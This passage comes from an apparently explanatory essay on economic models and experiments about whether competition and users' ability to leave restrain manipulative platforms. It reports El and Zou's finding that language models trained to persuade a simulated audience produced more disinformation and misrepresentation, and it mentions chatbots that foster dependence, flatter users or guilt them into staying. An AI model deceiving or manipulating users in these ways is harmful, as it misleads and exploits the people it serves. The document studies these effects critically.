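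A rival hotel now warns travellers about the extras and offers a room for $100 with everything included. The warning is true but brings in no guests, because travellers who believe it can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If this inconvenience costs them $10, they effectively pay $90, which is still less than $100. The rival has taught its competitor's customers how to get a better deal there. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

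A free video app might similarly earn much of its income from people whom autoplay keeps up at night. If a rival without autoplay charged a fee and publicized the problem, the people who took the warning seriously could keep the free app and switch autoplay off, while income from users who still stayed up watching funded their free service.

This argument holds only if customers can easily avoid the hidden drawback. If doing without the extras cost guests $20 or more, the cheaper room would lose its advantage. Users can often switch off autoplay, but they cannot switch off a ranking system's tendency to show them upsetting posts without giving up the ranking. A rival that does not manipulate people therefore has more to offer when the manipulation is part of the product.

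The argument also depends on enough customers overlooking the cost. If all customers were wary, they would assume that a hidden price was high, and firms would do better to reveal it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the machine over a printer's life.

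People can also misjudge their own future behaviour. Gabaix and Laibson refer to work by DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in which customers who do not recognize their self-control problems subsidize those who do. A company gains from delaying charges to the first group and making it tedious to cancel, because these customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. A free trial that turns into a monthly subscription works this way if enough people wrongly expect to cancel in time.

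### When misleading appeal lasts

As in Shapiro's model, the profit from misleading people depends on how long they take to find out. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or worthless. A worthless product eventually disappoints the user, but some are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early success, then earn money from in-game purchases.

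The user knows that glossy products exist, and treats each month without disappointment as some evidence that the product is good. But the user does not realize that the platform knows which products are glossy, because it has data on similar people. Suppose the user thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good and that half of all worthless products are glossy. If the gloss never faded, the user's confidence in a worthless glossy product would climb from 50% towards 67%. The price would climb too, because the platform charges what the user believes the product is worth.

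The platform has a reason to offer the glossy product, because it will not disappoint the user for some time, but also a reason to avoid it, because the user will stop paying after learning the truth. If the gloss lasts two weeks on average and a disappointment then takes another month to arrive, the user learns the truth after about six weeks, or after about 25 months if the gloss lasts two years.

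Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a product's misleading appeal fades quickly enough, the platform's data make both the platform and its users better off, because the platform does best by steering people towards good products. When the appeal lasts long enough, the platform earns more and its users are worse off. Both results hold for any given discount rate, so long-term planning does not necessarily restrain manipulation. Even a very patient company can profit from manipulation if the misleading appeal lasts long enough.

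A larger choice of products, which ordinarily helps customers, can hurt them by giving the platform more opportunities to mislead them. When users have little idea which products are better and superficial appeal lasts, a platform with many products will almost always have a superficially appealing one to offer.

The result depends heavily on users not knowing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could treat any offer other than the product they trusted most as a sign of manipulation, which would prevent the platform from using its extra knowledge. They leave open whether people will learn to do this as they get used to such platforms. Their model also has only one platform, so a disappointed user moves on to that platform's next offer, not to a competitor. They suggest that new platforms could help if those platforms can credibly commit to using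 data differently.

### Habit as an investment

Use can also change what people want. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that each person has a stock of past consumption that grows with use and fades over time. They call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later. For this to happen, past use must raise the value of present use enough to outweigh the person's concern about feeding a harmful habit. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

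Suppose a very impatient viewer's stock fades by 10% a week, and the viewer's weekly hours of watching equal 0.15 times the stock, minus 5. At a stock of 100, the viewer watches 10 hours a week, which replaces what fades, so the habit stays level. At a stock of 110, the viewer watches 11.5 hours while only 11 fade, so the habit grows, and after six months the viewer is watching about 15 hours a week. If the stock starts at 90, viewing falls below 5 hours a week within six months and eventually stops.

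Becker and Murphy call a balance point like this one an unstable steady state, near which a small push can have a large and lasting effect. They mention divorce and unemployment as events that can start an addiction, and a month of unusually well-chosen videos might do the same. Such a push makes people more likely to return, so a patient platform has more reason to manipulate them.

However, the people in this model foresee all of this. Someone who takes up smoking has weighed the future consequences and decided to accept them, so nobody has manipulated them, and they are not dependent in the sense of smoking more than they would choose on reflection. People with such foresight would also want better terms before they started. The model therefore supports the case against platforms only if users underestimate how strong their habits will become.

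Evidence on smoking does not settle whether people foresee dependence and avoid it. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier tests supporting Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction were fragile, but also that people smoke less after a state passes a tax increase and before it takes effect. Smokers therefore look ahead to some extent, but a person can foresee a habit and still fail to resist it.

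Becker and Murphy also expect strong addictions to end abruptly, because someone who cuts down a little soon wants the addictive good less and then cuts down further. Some of the heavy users a platform profits from may therefore quit suddenly, as in the model of the two selves.

### Doctorow's account of how platforms decay

The writer Cory Doctorow made the best-known public version of the argument about lock-in, which he named "enshittification" in 2022. *Tiktok's enshittification*, an essay on his blog Pluralistic, describes platforms that treat their users well at first, then exploit them to benefit business customers such as advertisers, then exploit the business customers too, and finally die. *Social Quitting* (2023) argues that the harder it is to leave a social media company, the worse it can treat both groups. This extends the limit in the first worked example to advertisers who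 also have nowhere better to go.

Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) reports that Doctorow regards the deals Amazon and Uber used to attract customers as predatory pricing, meaning prices set below cost to drive competitors out of business. Firms in Farrell and Klemperer's simple model also sell below cost at first, but only to win customers who will be profitable later. The firms' motive matters less to users than whether enough rivals survived to compete for them afterwards.

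Doctorow calls the decline "seemingly inevitable", partly because a platform can so easily change who benefits from it. Klemperer's work suggests that a firm that must offer everyone the same terms cannot treat its existing customers too badly while it still wants new ones. A platform that personalizes what each person sees may avoid this constraint by giving newcomers an excellent feed and long-standing users a worse one.

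His account also covers more than manipulation. A feed with twice as many advertisements is worse, but users can see the change. Such cases support the claim that people put up with a worse service when leaving is hard, but they do not show that bypassing people's judgment is profitable.

Doctorow agrees with the executives that users eventually leave. In the last stage of his story the platform dies, as he says happened to MySpace and Bebo, two early social networks. But a company that eventually loses its users can still have made more money than it would have by treating them well, like Shapiro's seller who uses up a good reputation for profit.

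## The case that competition for attention rewards manipulation

A third view holds that more rivals and easier switching, the remedies for lock-in, could make manipulation worse. In *Blind Spot* (2017), the legal scholar Tim Wu uses the term "attention brokers" for companies that attract people's attention and resell it to advertisers. Once people have no more time to give, one broker can grow only by taking time from another. Competition helps users if the better service wins that time, but it may reward manipulation if the service that is harder to put down wins it.

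### What an addictive platform chooses

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition for users' attention. Each platform is free, earns more the longer a user spends on it, and chooses only how addictive to make its service. The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which ones to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

Addictiveness makes the service worth less to the user but makes each additional minute more tempting. Habit can have both effects. In one interpretation Ichihashi and Kim offer, users judge their current use against a reference level set by past use, so someone with a strong habit needs more time on the app to feel as good as before. The user is far-sighted when deciding whether to join but short-sighted when deciding how long to stay. A demand for personal data can have the same two effects without any habit, because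 giving up the data makes joining less worthwhile and the personalization it allows makes the service harder to stop using.

Competition gives users an alternative, so a platform must offer a better deal to be worth joining. But it also lets the platform take users' time from a rival, and a more addictive service takes more of that time.

### Two apps and half an hour

Suppose that a user who spends *a* minutes on an app with addictiveness *d* gets enjoyment worth

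100 × (1 − e^(−(a − d)/50)) points

and that each minute on any app costs 1 point, because the user could be doing something else. This is a rescaled version of an example that Ichihashi and Kim plot. One can think of *d* as the minutes of use it takes to make up for the app's ill effects. Fifteen minutes on a harmless app (d = 0) give 25.9 points of enjoyment, and the next minute would add 1.47. If d = 3, fifteen minutes give only 21.3 points, but the next minute would add 1.56.

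If a user has 30 free minutes and only one app to use, the app's owner gains nothing by making it addictive, because the user would spend all 30 minutes on a harmless version anyway. The same is true if a single company offers two apps as a package.

Now suppose that two companies own the two apps. If both apps are harmless, the user spends 15 minutes on each and gains 21.8 points, net of the value of the time spent. If one company raises *d* to 3, its app gets 16.5 minutes and its rival's gets 13.5. When the rival does the same, each app gets 15 minutes again, but the user's net gain is only 12.7 points. Neither company has gained anything, yet each can still win time by raising *d* a little more. They stop at about *d* = 3.5, because beyond that point the user would be better off dropping one of the apps.

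| Free time | Market | Addictiveness *d* | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One app | 0 | 15.1 |
| 30 minutes | Two apps, one owner | 0 | 21.8 |
| 30 minutes | Two rival apps | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 60 minutes | One app | 15.3 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two apps, one owner | 0 | 30.2 |
| 60 minutes | Two rival apps | 10.4 | 5.0 |

A user with 30 free minutes is worse off with two rival apps than with one, but a user with 60 is better off with two. With 60 minutes and a single harmless app, the user would spend only about 35 minutes on it, so its owner makes it more addictive to get more of the hour, until the user gains nothing from it. A rival prevents this by giving the user an alternative. The user would do still better if one company owned both apps, because two harmless apps already fill the hour and the company has no more time to gain by making them addictive.

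Ichihashi and Kim prove that when users' time is scarce enough, competition makes platforms more addictive and users worse off than joint ownership does. When time is plentiful, competition leaves users at least as well off. Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing people's free time, since each platform's share of the day shrinks.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The result for scarce time depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that a joint owner picks the harmless version when addictiveness would earn it nothing. If the owner instead picked the most addictive version that users would accept, competition would help even when time is scarce. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to develop, since a company will not pay for features that don't get users to spend more time. If these features cost enough, rivals choose more addictiveness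 than a joint owner would, however much free time people have. The companies would then all earn more if they could agree to limit addictiveness.

If each user could join only one platform, the companies would compete to be that platform and would make their services harmless. Multi-homing, or using several platforms, makes it easier for users to cut back, but it also lets the companies compete for users' time.

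The harm is also limited to features that make a service worse while holding attention. If a feature makes a service both better and more engaging, as a well-chosen Spanish lesson might, competition gives people more of it.

The model covers manipulation only in part. Its users know how addictive each app is before joining and can stay away, so nobody is deceived. The app may still exploit the short-sighted self that decides when to stop. Ichihashi and Kim say the model does not suit people who can join an addictive service and use it cautiously. They also leave out network effects and differences between users. Their theorems show that competition can reward addictive design, but do not establish how scarce people's time actually is.

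### Usage limits and subscriptions

Some governments have limited use by law. In 2003, for example, Thailand banned young people from playing online games between 22:00 and 06:00. In the model, a limit on total time can help even people who would never choose it, because it changes what the companies build. If the user with a free hour may spend only 30 minutes on the two rival apps, addictiveness falls from 10.4 to 3.5 and the user's net value rises from 5.0 to 11.2. A limit on total time never removes addictiveness completely, because the companies still compete for the time that is allowed.

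A separate limit for each app works better. If the user may spend at most 30 minutes on each app, neither company can take time from the other, and both apps become harmless. The user can still spend the full hour on the apps and ends up 30.2 points ahead.

People cannot get these benefits by setting limits individually. A company with millions of users will not redesign its service because one of them sets a timer, so that person gives up time online and still faces the same addictive apps. Ichihashi and Kim find that when each user decides whether to set a limit, nobody does, although everyone could gain if they all did.

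In the model, charging users removes the motive for addictive design, because a platform funded by an entry fee earns nothing from extra minutes. But users can end up worse off. In the example with 30 free minutes, each rival could charge 6.7 points for a harmless app, the amount that a second app adds to the user's half hour. After paying both fees, the user would be 8.4 points ahead, compared with 11.2 with the free, mildly addictive apps. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users are always worse off with the fees when the total time people spend is fixed and there are at least two platforms. Addictive apps make it more attractive to drop one and spend the time on the other, so each company has to offer the user a better deal.

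Unlike this entry fee, a real subscription brings the company more money only if the user renews, so the company still gains from dependence that keeps people paying.

### An addictive rival can make an app behave better

Calvano and colleagues give a reason why an addictive app might lead its rivals to treat their users better. People who switch to a very addictive app tend to stay there, so the app they left has more difficulty winning them back, and this difficulty can lead it to treat its users better. For example, a mildly engaging video app might respond by showing fewer advertisements.

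How loyal the app's users must already be for this to work depends on the friction itself. In a simplified version of the model, where the app makes one investment in satisfaction at the start and then keeps users at that level, a small rise in friction makes it invest more only if

f > 1/(2 − cγ)

Here *f* is the chance that a user comes back after a visit, *c* is friction and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the app responds to a rival by treating users better only if *f* exceeds 50% when there is no friction, or about 91% when lapsed users never return. The more completely a rival captures people, the more loyal the app's users must already be.

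In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user joins once and the companies then compete for the user's time, whereas here the app may lose the user after any visit. An addictive rival therefore gives a company reason to copy it when users split their evening between the two apps, but reason to please users when one bad visit could lose them for good. Neither effect restrains the addictive rival itself.

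### When competing interests cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They consider a person who seeks advice from several AI models, each built by a company that wants to influence what the person does. They argue that competition can benefit the person even if no company shares the person's interests, as long as the companies' biases point in different directions.

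Suppose a patient would gain 6 points from drug A and 8 from drug B. The makers of the two drugs each run a chatbot that advises doctors. Each company cares about the patient's health but adds 4 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The maker of A therefore prefers drug A, valuing it at 10 and drug B at 8. The maker of B values drug A at 6 and drug B at 12. The average of the two companies' values is 8 for drug A and 10 for drug B. Both averages equal the patient's benefit plus 2, so the commercial biases cancel out.

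In general, if *u* is the user's interest and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the interests of *k* companies, the condition is

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + constant

where no weight *w* is negative. The user's interest is then a non-negative combination of the companies' interests. If the two sides never differ by more than ε, the user's expected result is at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company could gain by changing only its own model.

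The proof starts from a supposed equilibrium in which the user does badly. Any company could switch to the model that is best for the user, who would follow its advice. If this improved the user's outcome by more than 2ε, the weighted sum of the companies' interests would also rise, so at least one company would gain. That company would already have switched, so the situation could not have been an equilibrium. The proof works only if the user responds to good advice the same way whichever company gives it.

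When someone consults several biased advisers, their biases cancel only if the advisers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose interests add up exactly to hers. If each lawyer plans as if the other weren't there, the judge still decides a third of the cases wrongly.

### Why a shared interest in dependence does not cancel

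The condition fails if all the companies gain from the same harm. Suppose each company can offer either a helpful chatbot or one that fosters dependence. The user values these at 0.8 and 0.5, while every company values them at 0.6 and 0.9. Any combination of the companies' values with positive weights therefore reverses the user's ranking. The best approximation of the user's values gives the companies' values no weight and assigns 0.65 to both chatbots, an error of 0.15 for each. The theorem then guarantees the user at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.5, which is no more than the user gets from the chatbot that fosters dependence.

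Each chatbot company wants people to depend on its own chatbot, and these competing efforts can cancel out, like those of the rival drug makers. But the companies may all gain if people depend on some chatbot, so adding ten more with the same business model would not help. Adding a company that loses money when people overuse its chatbot might help, such as a health insurer that pays to treat people who become dependent.

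Collina and colleagues tested whether differing biases cancel in practice. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its ratings as the user's interests, and reworded its instructions 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best non-negative combination of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%. But the copies differed because of wording, and no company stood to profit from their errors. The tests show that varied errors can cancel, but not whether errors driven by a shared commercial motive would.

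The theory also assumes that users draw the right conclusions from the models' outputs. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in one version, where users sometimes choose worse options, but the worse an option is, the less likely they are to choose it. Such errors differ from a weakness that a company has learned to exploit. The models in this theory can withhold or slant information but cannot bypass the user's judgment, so the theory gives more reason to expect competition to limit biased advice than to expect it to limit manipulation.

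### Whether personalization helps

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many users who want different things. They assume that each company's interest divides into a separate part for each user, and that each user's interest is a non-negative combination of the companies' parts for that user. Under these assumptions, if companies can offer each user a different model, every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned one, because a company can win over a badly served user without changing what anyone else sees.

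Competition can fail to protect users if each company must offer everyone the same model. In one example, two companies both know something that would help two users. The first company would like user 1 to know it, but cares more about keeping it from user 2. The second company has the same preferences with the users reversed. Since neither company can tell one user without telling the other, both stay silent and both users are worse off.

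These results run against the worry that personalization helps companies exploit people, partly because the 2026 model assumes that each person can compare the available services and freely choose the best. A company that treats someone badly can then lose that person to a rival. A company that personalizes its service for people who are locked in, or who cannot tell how it treats them, does not face that risk. If every company gains from a particular user's dependence, the condition fails for that user with or without personalization.

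### What happens when models train to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models trained to win people over. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, speeches for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models throughout to stay true to the source.

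They then compared the trained and untrained models on new items and used another language model to look for false or harmful content. The results below are for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
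| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Problems increased in every combination of model and measure except Llama's social media posts, or nine of ten. For elections, the paper's summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language, whereas each row here describes a single model.

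Most of the extra wins cannot have come from the falsehoods the test detected. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, this would explain less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, falsehoods explain at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts. Much of the misleading content may therefore have been a side effect of learning a more persuasive style, rather than what won over the audience. A company might be able to remove it and keep most of the gain.

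The measure of disinformation is also rough, because it flags any text containing numbers that are missing from the source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and would miss a false claim without numbers.

### What a simulated audience can show

Real people shared the simulated customers' preference. El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result, but the statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them. Nobody ran a similar check on whether real voters or social media users would respond as the simulated ones did.

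The findings about harm depend more on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with only age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training still made the models more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

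The experiment also lacks a monopolist for comparison. Each model learned from contests between two of its own drafts, and a company without rivals could train a model to please its audience in the same way. The results support the claim that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when its instructions forbid this, but they do not show that a second company makes the problem worse, which Ichihashi and Kim's theory predicts when time is scarce.

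The simulated audience also could not learn from experience. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer might find out that this was false, return the case and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou suggest that real users could punish invented facts. The simulated customer makes one choice and never receives the case, so the experiment measures the immediate gain from a misleading message but not any later loss to the seller.

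## Whether users leave when a service gets worse

Unlike El and Zou's simulated customers, real users can leave, but they may take many months to do so, and only a long experiment will detect their leaving. Companies have run such experiments mainly on advertising, because they can control the number of ads and most people would rather see fewer. These experiments give the best available measurements of how readily users leave when a service gets worse, although showing more ads is only one way a service can get worse.

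### Long experiments with advertising

Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays audio ads between songs on its free version. From June 2014 to April 2016, it varied the number of ads for nine randomly chosen groups of about 1.8 million listeners each and compared them with a larger control group. The group with the most ads heard an average of 5.0 an hour, the control group 3.6, and the group with the fewest 2.7. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1%.

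Most of this decline came from people using Pandora less often. About 40% came from people who did not listen at all that month, 42% from the remaining listeners using the service on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days they used it.

The response grew slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have detected about a third of it. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice the extra ads and that habits change gradually. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, based on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also finds that listening takes over a year to settle. These results fit Zuckerberg's claim that unhappy people eventually stop using an app.

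But the lost listening was small compared with the extra advertising. The group with the most ads heard 38% more per hour than the control group and listened about 3% less in the final month, so Pandora still played this group roughly a third more ads (1.38 × 0.97 ≈ 1.34). The extra ads may have sold for lower prices, but the lost listening alone could not have cancelled out the gain. Pandora also earned money from listeners who escaped the ads by buying its ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month. *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads* (Price, 2018) reports that older listeners were as likely to subscribe as to stop listening altogether.

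*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured a milder form of exit, in which people keep searching but learn to ignore the ads. For about three months, one group of users saw a different selection of ads from another. Google then showed both groups the same kind of page, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked on ads had to come from what they had learned. Whether people kept clicking depended largely on the quality of the ads they had already seen.

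Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. But Google earns money when people click on its search ads, so it loses income as soon as people start ignoring the ads, even if nobody leaves. A service that charges advertisers for every ad shown has less reason to limit how many it shows.

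### How little Facebook users respond to ads

Facebook has run a long-term comparison of users who see ads and users who don't. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US government's claim that Meta is a monopoly, those who see no ads spend only 7% more time on Facebook. Teenagers are especially sensitive to ads, but Meta estimated that cutting their ads by 80% would lead them to use Facebook only 3% more often.

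Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied this group, which Facebook has maintained since 2013 and then contained 0.5% of its users. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta at the time. In 2022 they surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 13 countries. Those with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week. The researchers also offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small random share of the deals. The median person wanted $31.04 if they saw ads and $31.95 if they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

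This suggests that ads make people use Facebook somewhat less without making them value it much less. But the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone who had already left because of ads. The comparison may therefore understate both how much people dislike ads and how many users they drive away.

A more recent experiment did not depend on Meta's cooperation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 Americans who used Facebook on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for one group, and for another it replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads meant for other people. Each of these groups had its own control group.

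Hiding ads increased time on Facebook by about 6% over six weeks. This increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in analyses that gave less weight to extreme users. Replacing the ads had no clear effect in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it cut time on Facebook by 13%. Many participants had dropped out by then, though at similar rates in every group.

| Experiment | People and length | Change | Effect on time spent |
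|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora (Goli and colleagues) | Almost 35 million, 21 months | One more ad per hour (about 28% more) | −2.1% |
| Facebook without ads (U.S. District Court) | A small random share of users, since 2013 | No ads | +7% |
| Facebook, ads hidden (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 827, six weeks | 82% fewer ads seen | +6% |
| Facebook, ads replaced (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 983, 19 weeks | Same number of ads, less relevant | −13% |

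In each test that changed only the number of ads, 10% more ads meant roughly 0.7% less use. Pandora's listeners leave no friends behind when they switch services, yet they tolerate ads about as well as Facebook's users do, so network effects are probably not the main reason people put up with ads on Facebook.

A simpler explanation is that most people do not mind these ads much. European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions of its apps. When Meta charged from €5.99 a month for them, fewer than 0.01% of users accepted. If an extra ad does little harm, a small response to it is weak evidence of how people would respond to something worse. The replaced ads suggest that the response can be larger, since people reduced their use more when ads became less relevant than they increased it when most ads disappeared.

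### More ads for the people who tolerate them

Some people mind ads much more than others, and Meta takes advantage of this. The company tracks how often each person clicks on ads and how much ads reduce that person's use of its apps. The court found that Meta shows more ads to the people it predicts will cut back their use least.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found the same pattern from outside the company. Ads made up 12.8% of the average participant's Facebook feed, and about two-thirds of the variation in this share came from lasting differences between people. The share was nearly two percentage points lower for people the researchers predicted would be more sensitive to ads.

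A simple model shows who gains from this. Suppose an app shows *a* ads an hour, earns the same from each, and loses a fraction *s* of a person's ad-free use for every ad per hour. Its income from that person is proportional to

a(1 − sa)

which is highest when a = 1/(2s). Ana cuts her use by 10% for each ad per hour, and Ben cuts his by 5%. They would use the app equally if it had no ads. If the app can treat them differently, it shows Ana 5 ads an hour and Ben 10. If it has to show both the same number, it does best with about 6.7.

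Tailoring the number of ads to each user therefore helps Ana, who leaves easily, and makes things worse for Ben, who leaves less easily. When both had to get the same number, Ana's readiness to leave protected Ben too, much as Hirschman's alert customers protect the inert ones. A platform that can tell them apart can keep Ana without treating Ben well.

The court accepted that this amounts to charging some users a higher price, but not that it proves a monopoly, since cinemas with student discounts also charge customers different prices. The ruling concerns ads and contains no evidence that Meta tailors manipulation in this way. But a company could use the same kind of data to find out who will put up with manipulative prompts. The freedom to leave might then protect the average user fairly well but give almost no protection to the users least able to leave.

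### Which feeds bring people back

Unlike ads, which interrupt what people came for, a feed's ranking determines what they get. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people whose feeds are ranked by predicted clicks, likes and comments are substantially more likely to keep using a platform in the long run than people with chronological feeds. He adds that the leaders of platform companies would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small rise in retention.

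The researcher Jonathan Stray argued in an interview with Hendrix (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is plausible for many users, but people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives (*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, 2024).

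Platforms can retain even more people by also ranking for quality, which means showing less clickbait, spam and misleading material. Facebook's two-year test without some of its quality filters supported this. But Cunningham writes that nudity, hate speech and partisan posts usually attract users. The risk that users will leave therefore gives a platform a reason to remove content that disappoints them, but not content they like that does harm in other ways.

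Some platforms also ask users about individual posts and train software to predict the answers. Cunningham and colleagues heard from several companies that the predicted answers to at least one such question correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. As of 2024, they knew of no clear public evidence of such a link.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. A model that used past behaviour to predict whether a person would come back the next day was right 78% of the time, and adding the person's answer raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded activity, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return more than likes,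 shares or comments did.

The researchers asked other users "Was this video worth your time?" The answers did not significantly improve predictions of whether those users would return, beyond what the platform already knew. This casts some doubt on the view that people leave when a service stops being worthwhile. But one disappointing video may matter little, and a string of them might still drive people away after a few months. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results concern only short-term return.

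They also used predicted answers to the question about returning to adjust the ranking of videos in a 14-day test. Reports of bad content and other negative feedback fell by more than 1%, showing that people saw fewer things they disliked, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest had a similarly small gain of 0.1% in active users from recommending images that people are likely to save and look at again.

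Meta is continuing with this approach. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a ranking model trained on surveys and meant to encourage repeat visits. The survey asks how well a video matches the user's interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. A very similar question did not significantly improve Bakhshi and colleagues' predictions. A feed that suits people's interests may still make them more likely to stay over months, but the findings on next-day return provide little support for this.

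Much bigger changes to a product can affect how much time people spend on it much more than how many people leave. When Instagram introduced Reels, its feed of short videos from strangers, it withheld the feature from a randomly chosen group. The court reports that people with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram and opened it over 10% more often, but were only about 5% less likely to stop using it.

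Facebook also tried showing some people 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer. Users say in surveys that they want more of these posts, but time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. The court concluded that people's actions reveal what they really want. But someone with the two selves that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe would behave the same way, because the impulsive self decides how long to keep watching.

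### Falling opinion and steady use

Meta regularly asks users how satisfied they are with Facebook and Instagram, and whether they think the apps care about their users and are good for the world. The scores have fallen over the years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the monopoly case against Meta, argued that the apps had become worse and people kept using them because they had no alternative.

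The court disagreed, accepting testimony from Meta's head of survey research that the scores mainly reflect the company's reputation in the news. They rose, for example, when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they differ widely between countries where the apps are the same. The court also found that users had alternatives and were turning to them.

Much of this evidence came from Meta's own executives, though internal documents supported what they said. The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks, because the same app can show people very different posts in Mexico and Japan. But the FTC's reading requires evidence that the scores measure the apps' quality, and the scores changed in response to news about Zuckerberg's charity, which suggests that they often measure something else.

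The court's reading creates a different problem for the argument that users restrain platforms by leaving. News coverage sometimes reveals real misconduct, and sentiment toward Facebook fell furthest after the Cambridge Analytica scandal exposed serious weaknesses in its privacy protections. Yet one of Meta's studies found that sentiment had no significant and consistent effect on advertising revenue or on how often people posted, commented or liked things. If users think less of Facebook but keep using it as before, bad publicity cannot deter the company in the way Klein and Leffler's model requires.

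### Harm that people do not notice

Ads are easy to notice, and people annoyed by them usually know the cause. Someone whose feed gradually makes them more anxious may blame work or the news instead of the app. The advertising experiments could therefore overstate how readily people leave a platform that manipulates them.

But some evidence suggests that people can respond to a decline without knowing its cause. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not tell participants that the study concerned advertising, and the replaced ads looked like any others on Facebook. The participants still spent less time there after a few months.

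The experiments may also understate how many people would leave if a platform became worse for everyone. A Facebook user who sees extra ads in a test still has the same friends there, because the service has not changed for most of them. If everyone saw more ads, some friends might leave, and the platform would become less useful to those who remained, an effect that a test on a small random group cannot measure.

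The larger difficulty is that irrelevant ads give people another reason to close an app, while a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye may bring them back the next day.

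## Whether manipulation makes people come back more or less

The profit condition depends on *d*, the amount by which manipulation lowers a user's chance of staying. If manipulation makes people more likely to come back, *d* is negative. The evidence suggests that the sign of *d* depends on the tactic. People say they would leave a chatbot that acts clingy but return to one that flatters them.

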